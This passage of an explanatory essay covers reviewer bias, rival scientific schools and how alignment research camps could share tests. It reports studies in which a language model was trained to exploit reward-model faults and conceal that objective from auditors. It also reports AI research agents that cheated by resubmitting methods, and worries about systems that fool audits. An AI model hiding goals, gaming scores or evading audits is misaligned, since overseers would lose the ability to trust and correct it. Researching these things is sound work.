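Favouritism towards an institution is easier to measure than favouritism towards a school of thought, because records show where people work. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found that applicants for Swedish medical fellowships got an extra 0.22 points, on a scale from 0 to 4, from reviewers at their own institution. But colleagues often share ideas, so the extra points could reflect either kind of favouritism.

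### Neuroscientists judging validity

Teplitskiy's team tried to separate the two using the records of *PLOS ONE*, a journal that asks reviewers to ignore novelty and importance and judge only whether the science is valid. It accepts about 70% of submissions and has almost no limit on space, so a reviewer gains little by keeping a rival out. The researchers took 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts from 2011 and 2012 and counted the steps between each reviewer and the nearest author in the co-author network. A former co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two. They grouped everyone else at three or more.

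The researchers scored each recommendation from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept). Among first-round reviews of the same manuscript, former co-authors' recommendations averaged 0.42 points higher than those of reviewers three or more steps away. The gap was 0.23 points in a regression that also adjusted for reviewers' prominence. In a similar model, the most distant reviewers had a 20.4% chance of recommending rejection, compared with 7.1% for former co-authors.

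Reviewers two steps away in the network gave about 0.09 points more than those at three or more, though neither group had much to gain from helping the authors. Friendship could explain why co-authors favour each other, but it doesn't easily explain this gap. Teplitskiy and colleagues suspect that people who are close in the network tend to belong to the same school of thought, and therefore accept the same methods as valid. Neuroscience has many such divisions. Some researchers think the field pays too much attention to single neurons and too little to networks of them, and others disagree about how much we can learn about people from mice.

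Teplitskiy's team call these arguments only suggestive. Reviewers knew who the authors were, and editors didn't assign reviewers at random. Authors could suggest reviewers, and had suggested more than half of the former co-authors who reviewed their work. The regressions didn't adjust for this, so some of the gap may exist because authors suggested acquaintances they knew to be generous. Nobody measured the quality of the manuscripts, so the gap may mean that close reviewers were too kind or that distant ones were too harsh.

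The effect is also small compared with the ordinary disagreement among reviewers. Agreement among first-round reviewers was 0.19, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Distance in the network and the reviewers' prominence together explained less than 1% of the variation in scores for the same manuscript, so knowing how close each reviewer was to the authors would hardly have helped an editor predict who would like the paper.

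The *PLOS ONE* reviewers were asked only about validity, but they still agreed little. Their agreement was 0.19 on each of two statistical measures, compared with averages of 0.17 and 0.34 in an earlier meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal reviewing. So different views about what is important can't be the only reason reviewers disagree.

### Experts who are harder on their own field

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found in an experiment at an American medical school that experts can also be harsher on work close to their own. The school invited short proposals for research on hormone-related disease and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists from the host institution, some who had published on the disease and some with no connection to it. They gave each scientist 15 randomly assigned proposals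 and hid the names of both the authors and the evaluators.

The researchers measured how close an evaluator was to a proposal by comparing the keywords a librarian had given the proposal with the keywords on the evaluator's own publications. Evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. Moving from the closest evaluator to the most distant raised the score by about 0.9 points, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between proposals and for how strict each evaluator generally was. This is about half the standard deviation that remained in the scores after those adjustments.

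Boudreau and colleagues think experts score proposals close to their own work more harshly because they notice more, and most of the extra things they notice are faults. That fits the data, but the researchers had no independent measure of quality, so they couldn't check whether the harsher scores were more accurate. If experts were marking down competitors, they should have been especially hard on the very closest proposals, or on those that were both close and novel, but the study found neither pattern. Distant evaluators' scores also didn't vary more, as they would if distance just made people guess. Krisch reports in *Tough Crowd* that Stephen Gallo and colleagues also found that the harshest critiques often come from reviewers who know their field best.

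Boudreau's team also found that both near and distant evaluators gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, which matters to anyone starting a school. The team measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The evidence for this effect is weaker, because nobody can assign novelty at random and the most novel proposals may really have been less promising.

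### Reviewers who are both biased and better informed

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) studied how committees of scientists judge grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Li's 2013 draft of the paper describes data on almost 100,000 applications. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

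Good scientists get cited more, so simply checking whether applicants cited by committee members did better would have confused closeness with quality. Li instead compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of permanent ones. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary members, but their scientific qualifications are similar. If applicants cited by more permanent members do better, influence is therefore a more likely reason than quality. In the draft, each additional permanent member close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%. Teplitskiy's team give the published figure as 2.2%.

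Li also tested whether the close reviewers were right. Scientists often apply to the NIH with nearly finished research and publish it even if they don't get the money. This let her match both successful and unsuccessful applications to later papers and use citations to those papers as a measure of quality. Close reviewers favoured applicants in their own area, but they were also better at telling good applications from bad ones. She estimated that the average quality of funded projects would fall by around 3% if the NIH excluded close reviewers, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). In her abstract, Li concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

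Citations are a doubtful measure of quality where there are rival schools, because members of a large school have more colleagues to cite them. Citations would make a reviewer who simply prefers the large school's work look well informed. Teplitskiy's team point out that large schools also benefit when an editor chooses reviewers only for their expertise. The editor will more often pick someone from a large school, so authors in that school will get kinder reviews without anyone intending it.

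### Same topic, different school

In Boudreau's study, the closest evaluators were the harshest, while in Li's and Teplitskiy's they were kinder than the rest. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Boudreau's evaluators worked alone and didn't see the authors' names, whereas Li's NIH reviewers knew who had applied and discussed the applications together.

But the three studies also measured different kinds of closeness. Someone can work on the same topic as an author and reject the author's methods, or share the methods and know little about the topic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers who know a topic well take off 0.8 points for faults that others would miss, and that reviewers from the author's school add 0.5 points because they accept its usual assumptions. Compared with an outsider who has neither connection, a specialist from the author's school will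 be 0.3 points harsher, and a specialist from a rival school will be 0.8 points harsher. Comparing specialists with outsiders will therefore show that experts are hard on their own field, while comparing specialists with one another will show that they favour their own school.

This explanation roughly fits the design of the studies. Boudreau's evaluators differed a lot in knowledge, from specialists in the disease to people who had never worked on it. Journal editors usually pick reviewers who know the subject, so the *PLOS ONE* reviewers probably differed less in knowledge and more in whom they had worked with. Li's close reviewers had cited the applicant's work, which suggests both knowledge and sympathy, and she found signs of both. But no one has tested this explanation by measuring topic and school separately for the same reviewers.

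The head of the AI company could use the distinction when she reads reviews of her model's paper. An empirical researcher is more likely than a theorist to notice a missing baseline, but may never ask why the training method should work on a more capable system.

She might hope to get both kinds of criticism by putting both camps on one panel. Teplitskiy's team recommend something similar, because reviewers from different parts of the network can point out assumptions that the authors' friends share. The danger is that every camp ends up with a veto. *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review* (Smith, Kennard and colleagues, 2025) found that when reviewers' varied viewpoints make editors less certain about a paper, the editors tend to side with the most negative reviewer. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* also found, in experiments with 369 evaluators from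 seven universities, that evaluators were more likely to lower their scores after seeing worse ones from other people than to raise them after seeing better ones. It made no measurable difference whether the other evaluators worked on similar subjects.

The 2025 study also compared engineers with life scientists and found that both groups cared most about novelty and accuracy. People can therefore share criteria and still disagree about a paper.

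### Two committees from the same field

To know how much disagreement is ordinary, you need two groups from one field to judge the same papers. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has done this twice. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly split the reviewers into two committees and had both judge 166 of the submissions. The committees disagreed on 43 of them (26%). In 2021 the conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

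Those percentages understate how much the committees disagreed about which papers to accept. Each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, so most of their agreement was about what to reject. Each rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. If the committees had come from rival schools, it would have been easy to blame the disagreement on the schools' different standards.

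Suppose two panels each have to accept 22.5% of the papers, which is close to the rate in both experiments. The table shows how much disagreement to expect between them in different cases.

| How the panels choose | Papers on which they disagree |
|---|---|
| Both accept the same papers | 0% |
| Like the two NeurIPS committees | 23–26% |
| Each holds a separate lottery | 35% |
| Neither accepts anything the other accepts | 45% |

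The lottery figure is the chance that one panel accepts a paper and the other rejects it. Each panel accepts with probability 0.225 and rejects with probability 0.775, and either could be the one that accepts, so the chance is 2 × 0.225 × 0.775 ≈ 0.35.

If an empirical panel and an agent foundations panel disagreed on 26% of papers, we wouldn't need differences between schools to explain it. If they disagreed on clearly more than 35%, carelessness couldn't be the whole explanation, because random errors can raise disagreement only as far as 35%. One panel would have to be rejecting papers partly for the qualities that made the other accept them. Anything between 26% and 35% could be due to either schools or unusually erratic reviewers.

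To tell these apart, each camp would need two panels of its own. If two empirical panels disagreed with each other on 25% of the papers, two agent foundations panels did the same, and panels from different camps disagreed on 35%, the extra disagreement would probably come from the difference between camps. All the panels would need to accept the same share of papers, because otherwise a strict camp and a lenient one would disagree often even if they ranked every paper in the same order. The NeurIPS figures can't replace this comparison, because machine learning has schools too, and some of the disagreement in those experiments may have come from which school's reviewers a paper got.

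The test would also have to be large, because a few dozen papers would be too few to rule out chance. By a standard calculation, it would need about 330 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a rate of 25% and one of 35%.

Total disagreement is a poor measure of favouritism. If half the papers came from each camp, and each camp's panel accepted 30% of its own camp's papers and 15% of the other's, every author would be twice as likely to succeed with a friendly panel. Yet if the panels' choices were otherwise random, the favouritism would raise total disagreement only from 35% to 36%. Comparing how each panel treats the two camps' papers would work better, and about 120 papers from each camp would probably be enough to detect a gap this large. If both panels preferred the same camp's papers, those papers might be better, but quality alone couldn't explain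 each panel preferring its own camp's.

No known study has measured how much reviewers of alignment research favour their own school. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI can't be used to measure this, because it had no second panel from MIRI's own school to compare with the first.

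## Can rival schools agree on a common test?

Comparing review panels could measure how much the alignment camps disagree, but it wouldn't tell the head of the AI company which camp is right. For that she needs a test that the camps accept before they know the result. Some readers of Kuhn doubt that rival schools can have one, because he called rival paradigms incommensurable. According to the encyclopedia entry *Thomas Kuhn*, this means that their theories have no common measure. The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit fits a whole number of times into both. The diagonal is still longer than the side, so two things can be compared even if they lack a common unit.

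### Shared values and different weights

Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) lists five qualities that scientists look for when they compare theories. An accurate theory agrees with existing experiments and observations. A consistent one contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories about related matters. A theory has broad scope if it explains much more than it was designed to explain, and it is simple if it brings order to facts that would otherwise look unconnected. A fruitful theory leads to new phenomena, or to new relations among known ones.

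Scientists can share all five values and still choose different theories, because some of the values, such as simplicity, are ambiguous. Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of its motion, while Ptolemy needed two, but calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system. Having fewer circles made Copernicus's astronomy simpler in a way that mattered to Kepler and Galileo, but working astronomers more naturally judged simplicity by the amount of calculation.

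The values also conflict. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and pumps work. Accuracy alone could support either side of a dispute. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, and the older phlogiston theory explained why metals are more alike than their ores. Chemists had to decide which explanation mattered more, and Kuhn thought they could disagree about it without violating any scientific standard.

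The dispute over the AI model's paper looks similar. The experimentalists give most weight to accuracy, and the theorists to scope, because they want to know whether the training method works far beyond the systems tested. If the method beat its rivals on every criterion, both camps would prefer it whatever weights they used. They have trouble agreeing when a method is better on one criterion and worse on another.

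*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains Samir Okasha's argument that shared values can't determine the choice at all. He treated each value as a voter that ranks the theories. Suppose the ranking by accuracy is X, Y, Z, the ranking by simplicity is Y, Z, X, and the ranking by scope is Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y on two of the three values, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so majority voting picks no winner. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule for combining rankings that meets a few reasonable-sounding conditions lets a single voter decide everything.

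*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* replies that the threat disappears if we take seriously what Kuhn said about the subjective part of the choice. Arrow's theorem also assumes that we have only rankings. The camps could add up scores if they could measure how much more accurate X is and agreed on how much scope that accuracy is worth, but they disagree about this trade-off.

### Lakatos and Polanyi on who decides

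The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Kuhn had left the choice between theories to the crowd. In his essay in the volume by Lakatos and Musgrave, he wrote that, on Kuhn's view, a scientific revolution was "a matter for mob psychology". An earlier version, *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, called the change of paradigm a mystical conversion. Kuhn answered that this was a total misunderstanding. He had said that no proof could settle such choices, and scientists can have good reasons without proof.

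Lakatos wanted a standard that didn't belong to any school. He judged research programmes, which are series of theories that share a core of central claims. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change the assumptions around it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he called a programme progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts and some of the predictions come true. He called it degenerating if it only explains things after they happen. His example of success was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return. It came back at the end of 1758, after Halley's death.

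The alignment camps could probably all accept this standard, but it works too slowly for the head of the company, who can't wait decades to find out which camp was making progress. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, and found none. Lakatos says physicists took 25 years, and needed Einstein's new theory, to see the experiment as a great defeat for the ether. Michelson's 1907 Nobel Prize was for his precision instruments and the measurements he made with them, and he didn't mention the experiment in his Nobel lecture. Lakatos also allowed a degenerating programme to recover, so a researcher can reasonably stay with a failing one for a long time.

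Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought science didn't need a written standard. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he argued that scientists can hold a joint opinion, even though each understands only a tiny part of science, because each can also judge the fields next to their own. An astronomer can judge some physics and a physicist some chemistry, and chains of these overlaps connect astronomy to medicine. Scientists at opposite ends of a chain trust each other through the scientists between them, and Polanyi believed that this keeps standards uniform across science.

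Some alignment researchers can judge work from more than one school. A learning theorist, for example, can check a proof from agent foundations and follow an experiment on a language model. But Polanyi assumed that specialists in neighbouring fields mostly agree about work they can both judge, and in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, even reviewers from the same specialty disagreed about how hard a proof was.

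Polanyi's network can also be wrong as a whole. He described how physicists in 1947 ignored a series of experiments by Lord Rayleigh because they considered the results implausible, although they could find no fault with the experiments. He thought they had missed nothing by doing so, but he admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good work. Márta Fehér points out that in Polanyi's scheme only scientists may judge whether scientific results are true. A sceptic outside the network has no independent reason to accept their judgement.

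### Working together without agreeing

Rival groups can sometimes cooperate without settling what divides them. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison called the places where this happens trading zones. He took the idea from anthropologists' accounts of peoples who trade goods without agreeing on what the goods mean, often using a pidgin, a simplified language made for the purpose. One of his examples is the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where physicists thought in terms of electromagnetic fields and radio engineers in terms of circuits. They learned to describe a component by its inputs and outputs. The engineers could build from these descriptions, and no one had to use the full field theory.

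A company that uses linear probes to catch harmful requests is making a trade like this with interpretability researchers. It doesn't need a view on how networks represent ideas, as long as the probes flag the right requests. But the radar engineers and physicists already had a shared test, because both could see whether a radar set detected aircraft. A trading zone lets people with different theories share an existing test, but it doesn't create one.

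The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans proposed another way to bridge rival schools, which they called interactional expertise. It means command of a specialty's language and judgement without the ability to contribute to its research. Collins had spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves, and in 2006 he and his colleagues tested whether he had acquired this expertise. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven of the researchers couldn't decide, and the other two mistook Collins for the physicist.

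Someone with interactional expertise in two camps could help the head of the company by telling her whether the theorists have understood the experiment they dismiss. But Collins's judges were gravitational-wave physicists themselves, so the test could show that he talked like one of them but not that they were right. It's also hard to know when you have understood a rival school completely, as Paul Christiano found with MIRI.

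### Two trainings in one psychoanalytic society

Rival schools in the British Psycho-Analytical Society came to share a certificate without agreeing on a standard for it. In the early 1940s the society nearly split between followers of Melanie Klein and followers of Anna Freud. Klein interpreted young children's play much as analysts interpret what adults say when they talk freely, and she concluded that babies have rich unconscious fantasies from their first months. Anna Freud and her colleagues thought this went far beyond the evidence. The members argued about it in a long series of meetings, now known as the Controversial Discussions, without reaching agreement.

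They were also fighting over who would train new analysts. Every candidate had to undergo analysis with a senior member, and each side feared that the other would turn the candidates it analysed into disciples. Edward Glover, one of Klein's main opponents, resigned from the society in 1944. In 1946 the remaining members agreed on two parallel courses. Analysts from several groups, including Klein's, taught the first, and Anna Freud's group taught the second. Candidates from both qualified as members of the same society. Analysts who belonged to neither side formed a middle group, whose members later called themselves Independents.

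The arrangement kept the society together for decades and prevented either school from taking away the other's right to practise. But a patient could tell from an analyst's membership only that the analyst had completed one of the society's trainings, not whether Klein was right about babies. If the alignment camps set up a joint body to certify researchers or AI systems, they might reach a similar settlement. The head of the company would then have to be careful not to take the joint certificate as a sign that the camps agreed.

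### A joint experiment on consciousness

Consciousness researchers tried something more ambitious, an experiment that either of two rival theories could fail. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when their brains broadcast it across a wide network, in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters think the network with the highest phi is probably at the back of the cortex. The theories had developed separately, and the evidence for each depended heavily on the methods researchers chose.

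Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, who included leading supporters of both theories, published the plan for the experiment in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). The two sides and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the predictions, what would count as passing or failing, and how to interpret each outcome. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025).

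The team recruited 256 people and showed them faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. It scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and recorded the magnetic fields from the brains of another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls, which give much more precise recordings. Participants watched for particular pictures, so the researchers could separate the brain's response to seeing a picture from its response to doing the task.

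| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the information about what people see? | Mostly at the back, and the front adds nothing | The front must have it too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while a picture stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted, and the front responded to the appearance but not the disappearance |
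| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The front and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory |

The worst result for workspace theory was that none of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern when a picture disappeared. Weak equipment probably doesn't explain this, because the same methods found strong responses at the front when pictures appeared, and responses in visual areas when they disappeared.

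The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. This evidence is weaker because only 12 of the electrodes used for that analysis were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front. A second measure, which the researchers had not agreed on as the main test, found brief connections that fit workspace theory better.

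Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory stressed that activity at the back of the brain had lasted as they predicted, and blamed the missing synchrony on the shortage of electrodes. Supporters of workspace theory stressed the information the team had found at the front, and suggested that participants may not have paid much attention when a picture disappeared. The neutral researchers had already argued that people's experience clearly changed when the screen went blank, so workspace theory ought to explain it. They declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

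Both sides could respond in this way because the experiment could test only where each theory locates its mathematical or computational core in the brain, not the core itself. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that theorists might respond to bad results by changing the location and keeping the core. Lakatos would allow that if the revised theory went on to predict something new. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026) describes the next test of the two theories, which Gibbons, McBride and colleagues plan to run in monkeys and mice.

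Scientists outside the two schools were less willing to accept the contest. The team first presented results in June 2023, and the news coverage apparently provoked an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, according to ScienceAlert. Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reports that 124 scholars signed the letter, which appeared online on 15 September. One objection was that, under the theory, a grid of connected logic gates would be conscious even if the gates were doing nothing. David Chalmers, a philosopher who had worked on the joint experiment, compared using the word "pseudoscience" to dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute. According to The Conversation, both sides said they were protecting the field's reputation.

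Some of the critics later argued in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (2025) that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. If they are right, a better experiment on which brain regions are involved wouldn't answer their objection. The two schools in the experiment had accepted each other's theories as worth testing, but the people who signed the letter thought one of them shouldn't have been included.

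Still, unlike the reviews of MIRI's papers, the experiment left each school with a failure on record that it couldn't dismiss as a rival's unfair choice of test, because each had said in advance what would count against it.

### Tests that more than one alignment camp could score

Alignment researchers have produced at least two results that could mean something to more than one camp. The first came from computational mechanics, a physics theory about how much of a process's past you must remember to predict its future. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues used the theory to predict what they would find inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models.

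They generated strings of symbols with simple machines whose internal states were hidden from the network. In the main example, the machine has three states. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each state produces its own letter (A, B or C) 80% of the time and each of the other two letters 10% of the time. An observer who starts with no idea of the state and sees an A should be 80% confident that the machine is in state A. If the machine then has a 90% chance of staying in its state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others, her confidence in state A falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73% before the next letter arrives.

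Her beliefs about the three states add up to 100%, so we can draw them as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Every possible string of letters leads to a point. For the machine that Shai and colleagues used, these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. According to the theory, a perfect predictor has to keep track of these beliefs.

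The researchers trained a small transformer only to predict the next symbol, then looked for a linear map from its internal values to the triangle. The map reproduced the fractal. In another example, some beliefs gave the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The network still represented these beliefs differently, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol.

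Theorists can value this result because the mathematics came first and the shape was surprising. Interpretability researchers get a description of what a network represents, and experimentalists get a measured fit they can try to reproduce. Experimentalists had nothing comparable to check in logical induction, whose algorithm is impractically slow.

But a linear map is a kind of probe, and a probe can find information that a network doesn't use. The networks were also tiny, and the researchers knew the machine that had produced the data, whereas nobody has a list of the hidden states behind human language. Even if a system has accurate beliefs about the world, we may not know what it will try to do.

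Anthropic's exercise came closer to that question. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a language model a bad objective and asked other researchers to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their faults. The team first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 such faults, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of the faults, and it also exploited others it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

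Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary conversation.

Interpretability researchers and the empirical camp can both score this test, because the organisers knew the answer and the teams didn't. It also let researchers with different methods compete on one problem. However, four teams are too few to show which method was responsible for the results. The training data contained documents about the faults that the model was exploiting, so a team that found those documents had most of the answer. A model that developed a bad objective by accident might not have such documents in its training data.

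### Claims about systems that don't exist yet

An agent foundations researcher could accept both results and still dismiss the AI model's training method. In the belief-state experiment and in Anthropic's exercise, people built the thing they then looked for, and the systems were no more capable than the people studying them. The theorists worry about a system that can recognise and pass an audit. If Soares is right that abilities will at some point outrun alignment, a perfect audit record before that point might be weak evidence of what happens afterwards.

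The head of the company can narrow this gap by repeating the audit on a series of increasingly capable models and asking the camps to predict the results beforehand, as the consciousness researchers did. Suppose the experimentalists predict that the auditors will keep finding the objective about three times in four, and the theorists predict that this rate will fall below half by the third model. A steady rate would count against the theorists' forecast, while a sharp fall would count against handing over the research. If both camps agreed to the test before the first audit, it would be a public check on their expertise, but only for this one forecast.

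The theorists might refuse to make such a prediction. They could say that the auditors will do well on every model until the first one capable enough to fool them, with no warning beforehand. This position is consistent and may even be true. But it predicts the same results as the experimentalists' view for every system anyone can safely test, so she couldn't learn which camp is right from any audit of those systems.

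## Which camps have credited AI systems with research ability?

The empirical camp has given AI systems the most credit for research, usually for tasks that a computer can score. Most of the people who gave this credit worked for or with the company that built the system. Interpretability researchers have tested AI systems on explaining neurons and auditing models, and agent foundations researchers have accepted some proofs that AI systems helped find.

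### Ten failures that a computer can score

Researchers linked to Anthropic credited AI systems with research ability several times in 2026. In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that retrains a language model to correct a given safety failure with little human help. It reduced failures such as sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the more open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The paper reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented the work as relevant to whether its models could help to align themselves.

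In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce, one at a time, including deception, jailbreaks, sycophancy and making claims that a source doesn't support. The agents worked in teams of five on small models from other organisations. First, another group of agents surveyed the relevant research. Then each of the five chose a method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and posted the result for the other four to read. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade them to use test questions or to copy answers from a stronger model, and they couldn't rewrite a paper after seeing the result.

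On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed (for three tests, the cube root of their product). A method that closed 90%, 60% and 0% of three gaps would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring the hardest test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

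The results are the kind of evidence the empirical camp asks for. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents didn't know about. The methods worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. They nearly always helped in audits with Petri, a tool that tests a model in invented conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures after up to eight hours of work. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

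But the people never saw how their ideas performed, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Someone who learned that her method had failed one test could have changed it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. If, for example, all 150 methods were equally good and the measurement errors had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best one would look about 8 points better than it was. An error of that size couldn't explain the difference on deception, but the agents' chance to learn from 150 results might.

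In a second, fairer comparison, the researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so having a person set the direction gave no measurable advantage, although the agents in both groups had read the same survey of human research.

Most of the methods the agents tried were familiar. On sycophancy, 98% were versions of one approach, which built on a published one, and on power seeking, 95% came from one family of training methods. However, a language model rated the winning methods slightly more novel than the human ideas. When the researchers accepted only methods with a high novelty rating, the new winners did at least as well as the earlier ones on the main tests, but in the Petri audits one did much better and the other did worse.

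Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and made the final decision about which agents had cheated. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score. None of the 39 was a method the study reported. The true number may be higher, because a model could miss the same problems in other agents' work that it tends to miss in its own. The team published its code and benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the tests. The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits the restriction to "well-characterized" failures.

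The study also included a trial that was closer to handoff. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This brought the early version's score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after much more training. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that score, so the audit was no longer an independent check, and it covered only the same ten failures.

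Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a separate study in which teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

### The same model on open questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on problems without a score. The problems were the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables receives data unlike what it was prepared for. The agents had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and GPUs for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

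The reviewers gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had surveyed the literature, fixed broken GPU servers and run hundreds of experiments, although most of the study's collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but they abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that none would, a conclusion that one reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

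An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. The reviewers did find a few minor results interesting, such as one suggesting that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers doesn't make it misaligned more broadly.

These judges hadn't built the model, and they had spent months on the questions, far longer than an ordinary reviewer would. But they knew an AI had written the papers, might have preferred their own approach, and were co-authors of the study. Two questions are also a small sample. The verdict is still fairly convincing, because the AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms and both papers broke the conference's page limit.

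Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain the opposite verdicts. A difference between camps probably doesn't either, because both sets of judges wanted sound experiments. In Chen's study, people had already decided what evidence would answer the question by choosing the benchmarks, and the agents found out after each attempt whether their method was better. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what evidence they needed and when to give up on an approach.

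Alignment research includes many tasks of the second kind. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that people find it hard to supervise such tasks, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident that a system was aligned when it wasn't, even if no AI had tried to deceive them. Chen and colleagues cite this argument for starting with failures that benchmarks can measure. AI systems therefore get most of their credit for measurable tasks partly because researchers thought those were the safest to automate.

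### Papers accepted by outside reviewers

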